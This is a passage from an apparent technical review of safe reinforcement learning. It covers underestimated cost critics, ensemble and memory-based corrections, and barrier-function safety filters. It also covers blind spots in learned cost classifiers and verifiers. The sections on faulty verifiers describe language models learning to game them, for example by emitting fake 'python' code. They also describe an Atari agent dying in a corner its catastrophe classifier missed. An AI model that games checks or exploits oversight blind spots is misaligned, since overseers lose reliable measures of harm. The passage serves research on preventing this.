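Underestimates of future cost probably don't last as long as overestimates. An underestimate draws the agent to the states where it applies, and the costs incurred there give the critic the data to correct it, though the agent commits violations in the process. The agent avoids states whose cost is overestimated, so those errors may never be corrected.

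### Why cost estimates tolerate less error than reward estimates

Reward estimates need only rank actions correctly, but the multiplier update compares the cost estimate with an absolute limit. In the crossing example, the true excess of 0.5 should raise the multiplier by 0.05 at a step size of 0.1. The estimate of 1.75 instead lowers it by 0.025, so the penalty weakens while the robot is over its limit. Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier is infinite when the estimate is above the limit and zero when it is below. The best policies are near the limit, where even a tiny error can switch the best multiplier from one extreme to the other.

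How much an underestimate matters depends on how the algorithm estimates total cost. On-policy algorithms learn only from episodes that the current policy has just produced, so they can average the cost of those episodes directly. Off-policy algorithms also reuse experience from earlier policies. They need much less data, but the average cost of old episodes doesn't measure the current policy's cost, so they tend to rely on the critic. In Wu and colleagues' algorithm, the critics' output drives both the policy update and the multiplier update, so an underestimate makes a dangerous action look safe and also reduces the penalty for it.

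A small error in a critic's output can correspond to a much larger error in cost per episode. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) converts a limit per episode into a limit on the critic's discounted output. With its settings for simulated navigation (400 steps, a discount factor of 0.975 and a limit of 10 per episode), the limit on the critic's output is 1.0. A critic whose output is 0.2 too low therefore underestimates cost by about 2 units per episode.

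### Underestimation in experiments

Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, a common off-policy algorithm. During training, they repeatedly ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. In both tasks they present, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

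Gao and colleagues found the same bias in two on-policy algorithms, CPO and PID-Lagrangian, even though on-policy data are always fresh. PID-Lagrangian sets the multiplier from the current excess cost, its accumulated total and its trend. Both algorithms' critics gave estimates that were consistently and significantly too low across several environments when compared with averages over 1,000 episodes. Both papers plot the bias over training without summarizing its size, so it is hard to say which kind of algorithm has the larger bias.

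They also measured the bias only on the policy in training. Showing that this policy exploits the critic would require a comparison with a policy that wasn't optimized against it. Part of the bias may have a simpler cause. When costs are rare, most of a critic's training examples have a cost of zero, so the critic can fit almost all of them by predicting nearly zero everywhere. Such a critic underestimates future cost even before any policy is optimized against it.

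The results of Li and colleagues look partly like this. They used their algorithm, COX-Q, to train simulated robots on five navigation tasks with sparse costs, with ten runs per task. Its critics underestimated cost early in training, when the robots exceeded the cost limit in training and in tests. The bias then approached zero, and costs fell below the limit. In tests on two of these tasks, changing how the agent explores made little difference. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, rather than exploration, is the major bottleneck when costs are sparse. Because the error was worst at the start and faded with more data, slow learning explains it at least as well as selection among noisy predictions does.

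Methods that correct for noise should help when the underestimate comes from selection, but a critic trained on very few examples of costs needs more of them.

### Ensembles and the augmented Lagrangian

The most common remedy is to train several critics and add a margin wherever they disagree. Wu and colleagues use critics with the same architecture and the same training data, which differ only in their random initial weights. The algorithm replaces the single estimate with an upper confidence bound:

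$$\hat Q_{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \text{mean}_i\,\hat Q_i(s,a) + k \cdot \text{std}_i\,\hat Q_i(s,a).$$

The robot from the first section has an estimated cost of 1.8, a measured cost of 2.6 and a limit of 2. Suppose the 1.8 is the mean of six critics' estimates, which are 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. Their standard deviation is 0.26. With $k = 0.5$, the bound is 1.93, which is under the limit, so the algorithm continues to treat the policy as safe. With $k = 2$, the bound is 2.32, which is still below the measured cost but over the limit, so the multiplier rises.

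The value of $k$ has to be tuned. Wu and colleagues used 0.5 for every task but one. Without the margin ($k = 0$), violations rose significantly, and on two of the harder tasks the policy never learned to meet its limit. A very large $k$ lowered the cost further but limited the reward.

Although it is called a "confidence bound", a bound computed from six neural networks with a $k$ of 0.5 has no proven probability of holding. An algorithm can attach a probability to its margin when the problem has few enough states and actions to count visits. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) uses such counts and proves that, with probability at least $1 - 4\delta$, its confidence set contains the true dynamics in every episode.

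Wu and colleagues combine the ensemble with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty for missing the limit. In the policy update, this replaces the multiplier $\lambda$ with

$$\tilde\lambda = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(\hat C - d)\big),$$

where $\hat C$ is the upper bound on cost, $d$ is the limit and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\rho = 10$ and a limit of 2, an estimate of 2.1 triples the effective weight on cost to 1.5, and an estimate of 1.95 cuts it to zero. The ordinary multiplier would need many updates to move that far.

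The faster response keeps the policy from swinging back and forth across the limit. The agent then collects most of its data in one region, where the critics' estimates converge and the margin shrinks automatically. In the two tasks where Wu and colleagues tracked this, the disagreement between critics fell toward zero and the upper bound approached the true cost. They call the combined algorithm Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL).

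The penalty strength is another parameter to tune. Setting it to zero caused severe oscillations, and setting it too high slowed reward growth. The values used range from 10 on most tasks to 1,000 on two. A stronger penalty also doesn't correct the cost estimates. If all the critics underestimate cost by the same amount, the augmented Lagrangian enforces the wrong boundary more strictly.

CAL was also tested on a real advertising platform, where a policy that could change only once a week bid for 47,244 advertisers and had to achieve each one's target return. In the fourth week, CAL missed the target for 17.3% of advertisers, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other algorithms. Its reward, measured in payments, was more than twice that of the next best algorithm. This is good evidence that caution about cost needn't reduce reward, but the test compared whole algorithms, so it can't isolate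 the effect of the ensemble. A 17% miss rate would also be far too high for a constraint on injuries.

### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues raise the estimate only near known trouble. Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores states in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar stored states and computes an extra cost

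$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i} \frac{\xi}{l_i^2 + \xi}},$$

where $l_i$ is the distance to stored state $i$ and $\xi = 0.001$. An exact match contributes 1 to the sum, and a state at distance 0.1 contributes only 0.09, so the extra cost is concentrated around past violations. The critic's target becomes $c + \beta c^I + \gamma \hat Q(s',a')$. The weight $\beta$ goes up when the critic's estimate is below the discounted cost of recently sampled episodes and down when it is above.

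On four navigation and four locomotion tasks, MICE violated its limits much less than the comparison algorithms and earned similar or better reward. Its estimation bias stayed close to zero. Adding a fixed constant of 3, 5 or 15 to the cost estimate instead reduced the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Like tightened limits, a uniform increase does not distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones.

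That ablation doesn't show why MICE works. The extra cost corrects the critic's bias, but it also gives the agent a warning before it reaches a hazard, much like the distance penalty that helped PPO-Lagrangian in Tairan He and colleagues' experiments. Either effect could reduce violations. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving the agent the same warning without correcting the critic's bias.

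The agent must violate the constraint before the memory has anything to store. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that collecting unsafe states is prohibitively expensive in autonomous driving, and they suggest filling the memory from existing datasets. Searching for similar states also takes time proportional to the size of the memory multiplied by the number of training samples, though compressing the states first shortens the search. Using more neighbors made the policy safer but slowed training.

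The correction also shrinks during training by design. The formula for $\beta$ includes the factor $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of updates, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ this factor is below 0.01 by the 500th update. The proof that the critic converges to the true cost requires the extra cost to vanish, and it assumes a finite problem with a lookup table instead of a neural network. If a policy moved into a new dangerous region late in training, the formula would allow only a small correction to the critic there.

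### Truncated quantile critics

In COX-Q, each critic predicts a set of quantiles, which describe the whole distribution of future cost rather than only its average. The algorithm pools the quantiles from all critics, sorts them and drops the lowest few before computing a target. If two critics predict (0, 0, 2, 6) and (0, 1, 3, 8), the pooled mean is 2.5. Dropping the two lowest values raises it to about 3.3.

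Changing the number of dropped quantiles gives fine control over the bias. But truncating too much can suppress learning when rewards and costs are sparse, so Li and colleagues turned truncation off for the navigation tasks, even though they identified underestimation as the bottleneck there. In those tasks, they averaged the upper half of the quantiles when updating the policy and the multiplier. They kept cost truncation only in the locomotion tasks, where a robot incurs a cost at every step on which it exceeds a speed threshold.

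They also tested COX-Q in simulated traffic, again without truncating the cost quantiles. These are collisions in 2,000 test episodes per scenario:

| Scenario | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 | 186 | 99 |
| Intersection | 33 | 23 | 12 |
| T-junction | 55 | 36 | 21 |

The ordering is the same in all three scenarios, but Li and colleagues trained each policy only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. No algorithm came near the cost limit of 0.01 per episode, which allows two collisions in 2,000 episodes because each collision costs 10. Li and colleagues chose such a strict limit to keep the agents above it and test how they explore there. They attribute the poor results in overtaking to simulated cars that change lanes instantly and without signaling.

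Using an ensemble to encourage exploration conflicts with using it to avoid underestimating cost. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains several quantile critics, but it collects data using a lower bound on cost, subtracting the critics' disagreement instead of adding it. This leads the agent to places where the critics are unsure, and the data it collects there can reduce their uncertainty. In the traffic tests, a version of this method had 3,589 collisions and off-road events while training for the intersection, compared with 739 for CAL and 1,123 for COX-Q. COX-Q reduces the number by taking shorter exploratory steps when the predicted cost nears the limit. This safeguard depends on an accurate critic, and Li and colleagues warn that the critic may be inaccurate early in training.

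### Errors that the critics share

An ensemble's margin measures disagreement among the critics, so it can be too small when they all share the same error. If the error of critic $i$ is $b + e_i$, where $b$ is common to all the critics, the standard deviation depends only on the $e_i$. In the example with six critics, the mean was 0.8 too low and the standard deviation was 0.26, so $k$ would have had to be 3.1 for the estimate to reach the true cost. That is about six times the value that Wu and colleagues used on most tasks.

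There is direct evidence that cost critics share errors. Gao and colleagues trained two critics and used the higher of their estimates, the reverse of a standard fix for reward critics, which uses the lower. This reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it, and they attribute what remained to correlation between the networks. Wu and colleagues report that their upper bound, which is meant to overestimate cost, did not do so early in training on a task with sparse costs. Critics that have all seen almost no costs are likely to agree on a value near zero. Li and colleagues name the same weakness as the main limitation of COX-Q, whose critics all learn from one pool of quantiles and so may fail to disagree about unfamiliar actions.

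Giving each critic in an ensemble its own learning target avoids part of the problem. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) studies ensembles that estimate reward, where caution means estimating low. In many algorithms, all critics learn from one shared target that already includes the safety margin. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that this can raise some estimates instead of lowering them. A neural network generalizes between states, sometimes with a negative weight, so a penalty on one state can raise the estimate for another. In 221 of 1,000 simulated toy problems, the shared-target method gave at least one state a bonus. This can't happen when each critic learns from its own target, and on difficult maze tasks only the version with separate targets succeeded. CAL's critics have separate targets, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

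Separate targets don't make up for missing data, however. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that ensembles could need an extra penalty on unfamiliar actions when a dataset covered only a narrow range of behavior, such as recordings of experts. The same problem is worrying for cost critics, because careful operators produce records with hardly any accidents, and every critic trained on those records could predict that accidents won't happen.

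Using independent networks also slows training. In their tests, training with 4 separate networks ran at 64% of the speed of training with one, and training with 64 ran at 11%. Networks that shared most of their layers ran at 88% of that speed even with 64 outputs, but they were unreliable on the hard mazes. For cost critics, Wu and colleagues used 4 to 6 networks and found that adding more helped mainly on a harder task.

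### What overestimation costs in reward

If an upper bound really is above the true cost, any policy that keeps the bound within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. But the bound also rules out some safe policies, and the best of these are often close to the limit.

Wu and colleagues accept this objection but argue that the loss is temporary, because the margin shrinks as the critics learn. Their results mostly support this. CAL eventually earned about as much reward as the best on-policy algorithms while using far fewer samples, although one of those algorithms earned more on several navigation tasks.

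The loss of reward seems to depend on how well the underlying models predict. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) take the highest estimate from an ensemble of cost critics. They use it after training to make actions less likely if their predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget. For a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, this reduced cost by 74% and raised reward by 31%. For another simulated robot, HalfCheetah, it reduced cost by 81% but also reduced reward by 39%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that this may be because their model's prediction error was largest for HalfCheetah. They changed several things at once, so the 39% drop can't be attributed to taking the highest estimate alone.

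The same settings can also make a policy far more cautious in one task than in another. Wu and colleagues ran CAL with 20 updates per step of experience on locomotion tasks where the cost was the robot's speed, so it was never absent for long. When Li and colleagues used a yes-or-no cost, they found that so many updates quickly made the policy too conservative, and they reduced the number to one.

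The argument that the loss is temporary fails when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, because no new data arrive to settle the critics' disagreements. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, use pessimistic cost estimates in this setting and also keep the policy close to the one that produced the data. They prove a bound on how much more cost the new policy can incur, but the bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, but the bound allows an increase of 1,400 when the policies differ by 0.01 in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

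*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead generates artificial examples of unsafe and unfamiliar actions and trains the cost critic to overestimate their cost. This deals with the case in which all critics give similar estimates because their training data contains no accidents. It also raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions that are in fact safe, and an agent limited to a fixed dataset cannot find out which ones those are.

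## Blind spots in learned cost classifiers

When a classifier trained on examples provides the cost signal, its mistakes become part of the measured cost, so a better cost critic can't remove them.

### From labels to a cost

Learning the cost makes sense when people can recognize unsafe behavior but can't write a formula for it, as with aggressive lane changes. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, train such a classifier in rounds. The agent acts for a while, and an evaluator reviews its behavior in segments, marking a segment unsafe if the agent entered an unsafe state at any point in it. Every step takes the label of its segment. A neural network then learns to predict the probability $\hat p(s,a)$ that a step is safe, and the cost is

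$$c(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat p(s,a) < \tfrac12 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

PPO-Lagrangian improves the policy against this cost, the new policy produces new behavior to label, and the cycle repeats.

This labeling rule errs toward caution. It labels every unsafe step unsafe, along with any safe step that shares a segment with one. Chirra and colleagues prove that the classifier with the lowest training loss never underestimates cost, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. But the proof assumes that the labeled data cover every state. For a state with no labels, their formula for the best classifier divides zero by zero, and a real network extrapolates from labeled steps that look similar.

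### Random and systematic false negatives

A false negative is an unsafe step that the classifier scores as safe. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in automatic graders, and the distinction applies equally well to cost classifiers. An error is random if it depends on nothing about the case except the correct verdict, and systematic if it depends on some other property, such as the lighting in an image or a keyword in a text.

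Suppose a classifier overlooks each of the delivery robot's near misses with probability 0.2. Over many shifts, the measured cost averages 80% of the true cost for every policy. A robot that appears to have 2 near misses per shift really has 2.5, and an engineer who knows the error rate can correct for it by lowering the limit from 2 to 1.6. Until then, the limit is looser than intended, but because the errors are random, driving differently doesn't increase the share of near misses that the classifier overlooks.

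Now suppose the classifier flags every near miss in dry weather but none in the rain, and 20% of near misses happen in the rain. The error rate is the same, but a policy can now lower its measured cost to zero by making all its deliveries in the rain.

A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, so all its errors are technically systematic. But some are scattered so thinly across the inputs that a policy can't target them, and these should behave much like random noise.

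### Why test accuracy says little

Suppose engineers replace the robot's half-meter counter with a classifier that scores camera images. They test it on 10,000 images. In 100 of them, the robot is so close behind a pedestrian that the person's coat fills the frame. The classifier scores all 100 as safe, probably because they resemble images of a wall. It scores the other 9,900 correctly, so its accuracy is 99%.

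Driving right behind a pedestrian is a quick way through a crowd, and it is in the classifier's blind spot. If training produces a policy that does this on 95% of its steps, the share of steps in the blind spot rises from 1% to 95%. The classifier's accuracy then falls from 99% to 5%, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed.

Accuracy is a poor measure even before the policy changes, because unsafe steps are usually rare. If 200 of the 10,000 images show unsafe steps, the classifier misses half of them, and one that labeled every image safe would be 98% accurate. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* points to a better measure, the share of truly costly steps that the model recognizes as costly, measured on the states the policy visits. In the example, this share is 50% on the test images and close to zero on the states the trained policy visits.

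Selection can cause a shift this large without any training. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyze a system that draws $N$ answers from a language model, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. Suppose 1% of answers are unsafe, pass the safety model and score higher than any safe answer. The system returns one of these with probability $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the safety model's average error is, as long as $N$ is large enough. The result depends on the unsafe answers scoring higher, because drawing more answers wouldn't favor them if they scored no better than the safe ones.

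### When a policy can exploit a blind spot

Training moves a policy into a blind spot only if the policy can reach it, the classifier reliably misses the harm there, and going there yields more reward.

Training reinforces only behavior that occurs, so an agent can learn to exploit a blind spot only if exploration leads there. If the robot never moves directly behind a pedestrian during exploration, it can't learn that the classifier assigns no cost to being there.

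Reliability matters by degrees. Say the classifier misses each unsafe step in some region with probability $q$. Then $n$ unsafe steps there add $n(1-q)$ to the measured cost on average, and a policy with no other costs can take

$$n = \frac{d}{1-q}$$

of them before it reaches the limit. With a limit of 2, this allows 4 unsafe steps at a miss rate of 50%, 20 at a miss rate of 90%, and any number at 100%.

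Training favors the blind spot when the reward there exceeds the reward the policy could get elsewhere minus $\lambda$ times the cost of going elsewhere. Tightening the constraint can therefore strengthen the incentive to enter the blind spot, as with the route past the school.

### Experiments with faulty verifiers

The best controlled evidence comes from language models that learn tasks such as arithmetic and programming. A verifier, which may be a simple program or another model, gives a reward of 1 if it accepts an answer and 0 otherwise. When a verifier accepts a wrong answer, it makes the same kind of mistake as a cost classifier that overlooks harm. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of such errors and conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. The most dramatic numbers in the survey come from Egashira and colleagues.

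Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where an exact verifier is easy to write, and then added faults to the verifier on purpose. Training lasted 500 steps with 256 answers per step. Afterwards they tested each model on 500 new sums, with these results:

| Fault added to the verifier | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
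| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points. The "python" fault left both models far worse than before training, when they solved about a fifth of the sums.

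The models learned to write imitation program code and make up a number as its output, rather than just adding the word "python" to an ordinary solution. "Certainly" usually came at the start of a sound solution, so rewarding it did less damage. But once nearly every answer earned the full reward, the reward gave little signal for further improvement.

How often the model already used the phrase that fooled the verifier made a clear difference. In one comparison, the verifier accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Two of these phrases were about equally associated with wrong answers, but the model already used "reason step by" in 12.8% of its answers and "let me verify" in 5.9%. Accuracy was about 2% after training with the first phrase and 89% with the second, though each was a single run. A different model never wrote the trigger word "python" during training, so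 it learned as if the verifier had no fault.

Egashira and colleagues also varied how reliably the "python" fault worked. When the fault worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. When the fault worked half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was almost normal.

Gupta and Joshi write that the models didn't exploit the fault in this last case because its "conditional advantage" was too low. That can't be the reason, because Egashira and colleagues define conditional advantage as how far above average the exact verifier scores answers containing the trigger, which doesn't depend on how often the fault works. A likelier explanation is that solving the sums earned more reward. A wrong answer with a trigger that works half the time earns 0.5 on average, and a model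 that can solve 80% of the sums earns more by solving them. This doesn't explain why the models ignored the trigger early on, when they solved only about 20% of the sums.

A fault that accepts fewer wrong answers can also do more damage. Egashira and colleagues changed the rule that accepts nearly correct answers so that it accepted only those on one side of the right value. This halved the range of accepted wrong answers, but the models, especially OLMo, ended up less accurate.

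Faults that nobody planted can have the same effect. In one run described by Gupta and Joshi, the verifier was a language model that tended to approve generic openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the verifier accepted. But not every real fault is exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a standard set of programming tests that let some wrong programs pass. According to Gupta and Joshi, the faulty tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but didn't affect accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of false acceptances didn't grow over 800 training steps.

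### From reward to cost

All these verifiers supplied rewards rather than costs. The same basic mechanism should apply to cost classifiers, because a constrained agent learns from $r - \lambda c$, and a missed cost raises that score just as a false acceptance raises a reward. As with the verifiers, a blind spot should affect a policy only if the policy enters it.

A false acceptance rewards the agent directly, whereas a missed cost only removes a penalty. The robot gains nothing by following pedestrians closely unless this gets parcels delivered sooner, so many blind spots in cost classifiers are probably harmless. But designers add constraints mainly where unsafe behavior would otherwise increase reward, so the blind spots that matter most are likely to involve behavior the agent gains from.

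The finding about the fault that worked half the time is less reassuring for costs. In the arithmetic task, using the trigger and answering correctly were competing ways to earn the same reward. Under a cost limit, a classifier that misses half the harm in some region lets the policy do twice as much harm there, and training favors doing so if the region is rewarding.

Exploiting a cost should also be harder to notice. Anyone who read the "python" models' answers would see that they had stopped solving sums, but a robot that exploits its cost classifier still delivers parcels, perhaps more than before, while its measured cost stays under the limit. The fall from 85.6% to 0.6% is therefore good evidence that optimization can find a consistent error, but it is little help in estimating how much harm a constrained agent would do.

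### Learned costs compared with true costs

A direct test would train a constrained policy against a fixed classifier learned from labels, then compare learned cost with true cost for both that policy and one never optimized against the classifier. Few published experiments come close to this.

The clearest case of exploitation comes from *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). A person watched an agent learn Atari games and blocked any action about to cause an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic. A classifier then learned to imitate the person and took over, blocking actions and penalizing the agent for trying them. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The agent had an incentive to lose one, because dying at the right moment let it repeat the level and collect more points than it could on the next level.

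The classifier prevented most deaths early in training. But after 16 million frames, the agent began to run along the very top of the screen to the right corner, where it waited for the Coyote to kill it. The classifier didn't block this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples. The average death rate was 0.002 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the classifier, the death rate fell to 0.0001.

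The Road Runner case meets all three conditions. Random exploration could reach the corner, the classifier kept failing there, and dying there raised the score. The death rate had also risen briefly earlier in training, but reward fell each time, so Saunders and colleagues treat those episodes as ordinary classifier failures. In Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle too low, the classifier blocked every attempt, even by an agent that had been trained to seek out the forbidden zone. Neither experiment used a cost limit or a multiplier, so they resemble the constrained problem but are not instances of it.

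Experiments that do use a cost limit have mostly gone well. In simulated tasks, Chirra and colleagues' agents stayed near their limits on the true cost. The highest average true cost relative to its limit was 41.3, against a limit of 40. On the same task, the best run of an agent trained on the true cost had a cost of 41.7. The cost classifiers in these experiments kept receiving new labels during training. In a separate test, they froze a classifier learned with a simple robot, Point, and used it to train another robot, Doggo, from scratch. With a limit of 40, Doggo's true cost averaged 37.3 when it was trained on the learned cost and 40.9 when it was trained on the true cost.

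That is the closest thing to the direct test, and it shows no exploitation. But it had only three runs per setting, and Doggo hardly managed the task with either cost, so it didn't test the classifier hard. Doggo's average return was 1.2 with the learned cost and 1.5 with the true cost, while Point earned about 25 on its version of the task.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) learns a cost from verdicts on whole or partial episodes, without knowing the true cost or its limit. On eight tasks with a limit of 25, its policies had average true costs between 11 and 24. A simpler baseline averaged 284 on Hopper and 100 on HalfCheetah, where PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost averaged 29 and 2. Exploitation could explain the baseline's high costs, but so could a bad estimate of the limit, which the baseline also had to infer, or a classifier that was inaccurate everywhere.

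Simple constraints may leave less room for blind spots. In *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the learned constraint is a logical formula with adjustable numbers. The resulting policies behaved safely about as often as those trained with the true formula. The learned formula made almost no classification errors when it had few numbers to fit, but more errors when it had 16.

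### Ensembles, abstention and asymmetric losses

Ensembles of classifiers have the same weakness as ensembles of cost critics, since their members can share an error even when trained on different data. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies that learn from episodes a classifier has labeled successful. In one round, the robot often ended with the object held at the edge of a basket, which looks like success, and the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures (33%). Huang and colleagues then gave the same episodes to five ready-made models. Three accepted more of the failures, one accepted 23%, and the largest accepted 3% but also rejected 31% of real successes. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for text, where nine leading language models used as judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

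Abstention means not relying on the classifier for unfamiliar inputs, and instead counting them as unsafe or asking a person. Chirra and colleagues use a version of this to decide what to label. They group similar states and count how often each group has appeared in the labeled data. They send an episode to the evaluator if it has enough states from groups that have never appeared. With about 2,000 queries, this worked better than choosing episodes at random or choosing those where the classifier was least certain. Novelty has an advantage over uncertainty here because a classifier can be confident in a region where it has no data.

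But blind spots can include familiar inputs. In the example of the coat that fills the frame, 1% of the test images came from the blind spot, and the training set could have included such images too. Some of the Road Runner labels were wrong. A classifier that abstains only on novel inputs would miss both problems.

A related safeguard keeps the whole policy close to familiar behavior. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent to perform well under the worst true reward consistent with the written reward on the steps a reference policy takes. On steps the reference policy never takes, the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, so their guarantee covers only policies that avoid those steps.

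Wachi and colleagues bound the remaining risk in their setting. If a share $\kappa$ of the answers that pass the safety model are unsafe, and the final selection differs from those answers by a chi-squared divergence of $D$, then the chance of an unsafe output is at most

$$\kappa + \sqrt{D\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}.$$

With $\kappa = 1\%$, this is 4.1% at $D = 0.1$ and 10.9% at $D = 1$. Staying close to the original distribution limits how far selection can amplify the errors, but it also limits how much the policy can improve. The original 1% remains even when $D = 0$.

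An asymmetric loss makes a missed harm count more than a false alarm when the classifier is trained. If it counts $w$ times as much, a classifier that estimates the probability of harm as $p$ minimizes its expected loss by flagging the step when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+w}.$$

With $w = 9$, it flags every step with an estimated risk above 10%. This catches cases where the classifier is uncertain, but in a blind spot the classifier is confident that the risk is low. If it puts the risk of a coat-filled image at 1%, $w$ must exceed 99 for it to flag the image. At that setting it would also flag every other step with an estimated risk above 1%, and the robot might hardly move. Saunders and colleagues chose a threshold meant to eliminate false negatives, and the agent in Road Runner still got past it.

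This kind of caution also reduces reward. Chirra and colleagues' labeling rule overestimated cost most in the Car Circle task, where their agents averaged a return of 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best run using the true cost. Raising the cost limit to compensate recovered some of the reward, but the safety guarantee no longer holds if the increase is larger than the overestimate.

Engineers can also search for blind spots before a policy exploits them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested verifiers that contained realistic programming mistakes, such as accepting the first number in a response regardless of what follows. Simple search reliably found wrong answers that these verifiers accepted. The same approach should work for a cost classifier wherever a simulator or a person can supply the true label. However, a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a blind spot. Gupta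 and Joshi describe a language-model judge that researchers had retrained on the inputs known to fool it. The retraining prevented the collapses seen earlier, but a new search found further inputs that made the judge accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers.

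## Learned safety filters and barrier functions

A Lagrange multiplier limits a policy's average cost, whereas a safety filter checks each action. Before the agent acts, the filter predicts what the proposed action will do and substitutes another if the result looks unsafe. This can prevent harm that a limit on the average would permit, such as twenty near misses in one shift. But if the filter's predictions are learned from data, they can be wrong for many of the same reasons as a learned cost.

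### How a barrier function limits an action

Many filters use a control barrier function, a function $h$ that gives each state a number. The states with $h(s) \ge 0$ form the safe set. At every step, the filter requires

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1.$$

If $h$ starts at or above zero, this condition keeps it there. The rate $\eta$ determines how fast the agent may approach the boundary. At $\eta = 0.1$, $h$ may lose up to a tenth of its value per step. A valid barrier function must be negative in every state the designers consider unsafe, and every state in the safe set must have at least one action that meets the condition.

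Suppose the delivery robot is driving toward a person and must stay 0.5 meters away. Let $h$ be the distance in meters minus 0.5. Ten times a second, the robot picks a speed $v$ between −0.5 (reverse) and 1.5 meters per second, so if the person stands still, each step lowers $h$ by $0.1v$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the condition $h - 0.1v \ge 0.9h$ simplifies to $v \le h$. At a distance of 2.5 meters, $h$ is 2 and the filter allows any speed. At 1.5 meters, $h$ is 1, and the filter reduces a proposed speed of 1.5 to 1.0. Stopping would also be safe, but the filter chooses the allowed action closest to the proposed one:

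$$u^{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u^{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition.}$$

The speed limit falls as the robot gets closer, so the robot slows down gradually and never comes within half a meter.

### A wrong model or a wrong barrier

Now suppose the filter's model was learned from recordings of people who mostly stood still, and this person is walking toward the robot at 0.5 meters per second. At each step, $h$ falls by 0.05 more than the model predicts. With 4 centimeters to spare ($h = 0.04$), the filter allows a speed of 0.04 meters per second and predicts that $h$ will be 0.036. The actual value is −0.014, so the filter has allowed an unsafe action.

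The usual remedy is a safety margin $\rho$, which raises the requirement to $(1-\eta)h + \rho$. A margin of 0.05 covers the error exactly. The speed limit becomes $v \le h - 0.5$, so the robot stops a meter away from the person and backs up if the person keeps coming.

The barrier can also be wrong. If engineers fit $h$ to examples, it may be positive in an unsafe state, and even a perfect model of motion won't help. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) learned barriers for CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. The agent earned 1 for every safe step, and the episode ended at the first violation. At a discount factor of 0.99, a state from which the agent can stay safe forever has a value of 100, while a state that must lead to failure within ten steps has a value of at most 9.6. Subtracting 50 from the learned value therefore gives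 a candidate for $h$.

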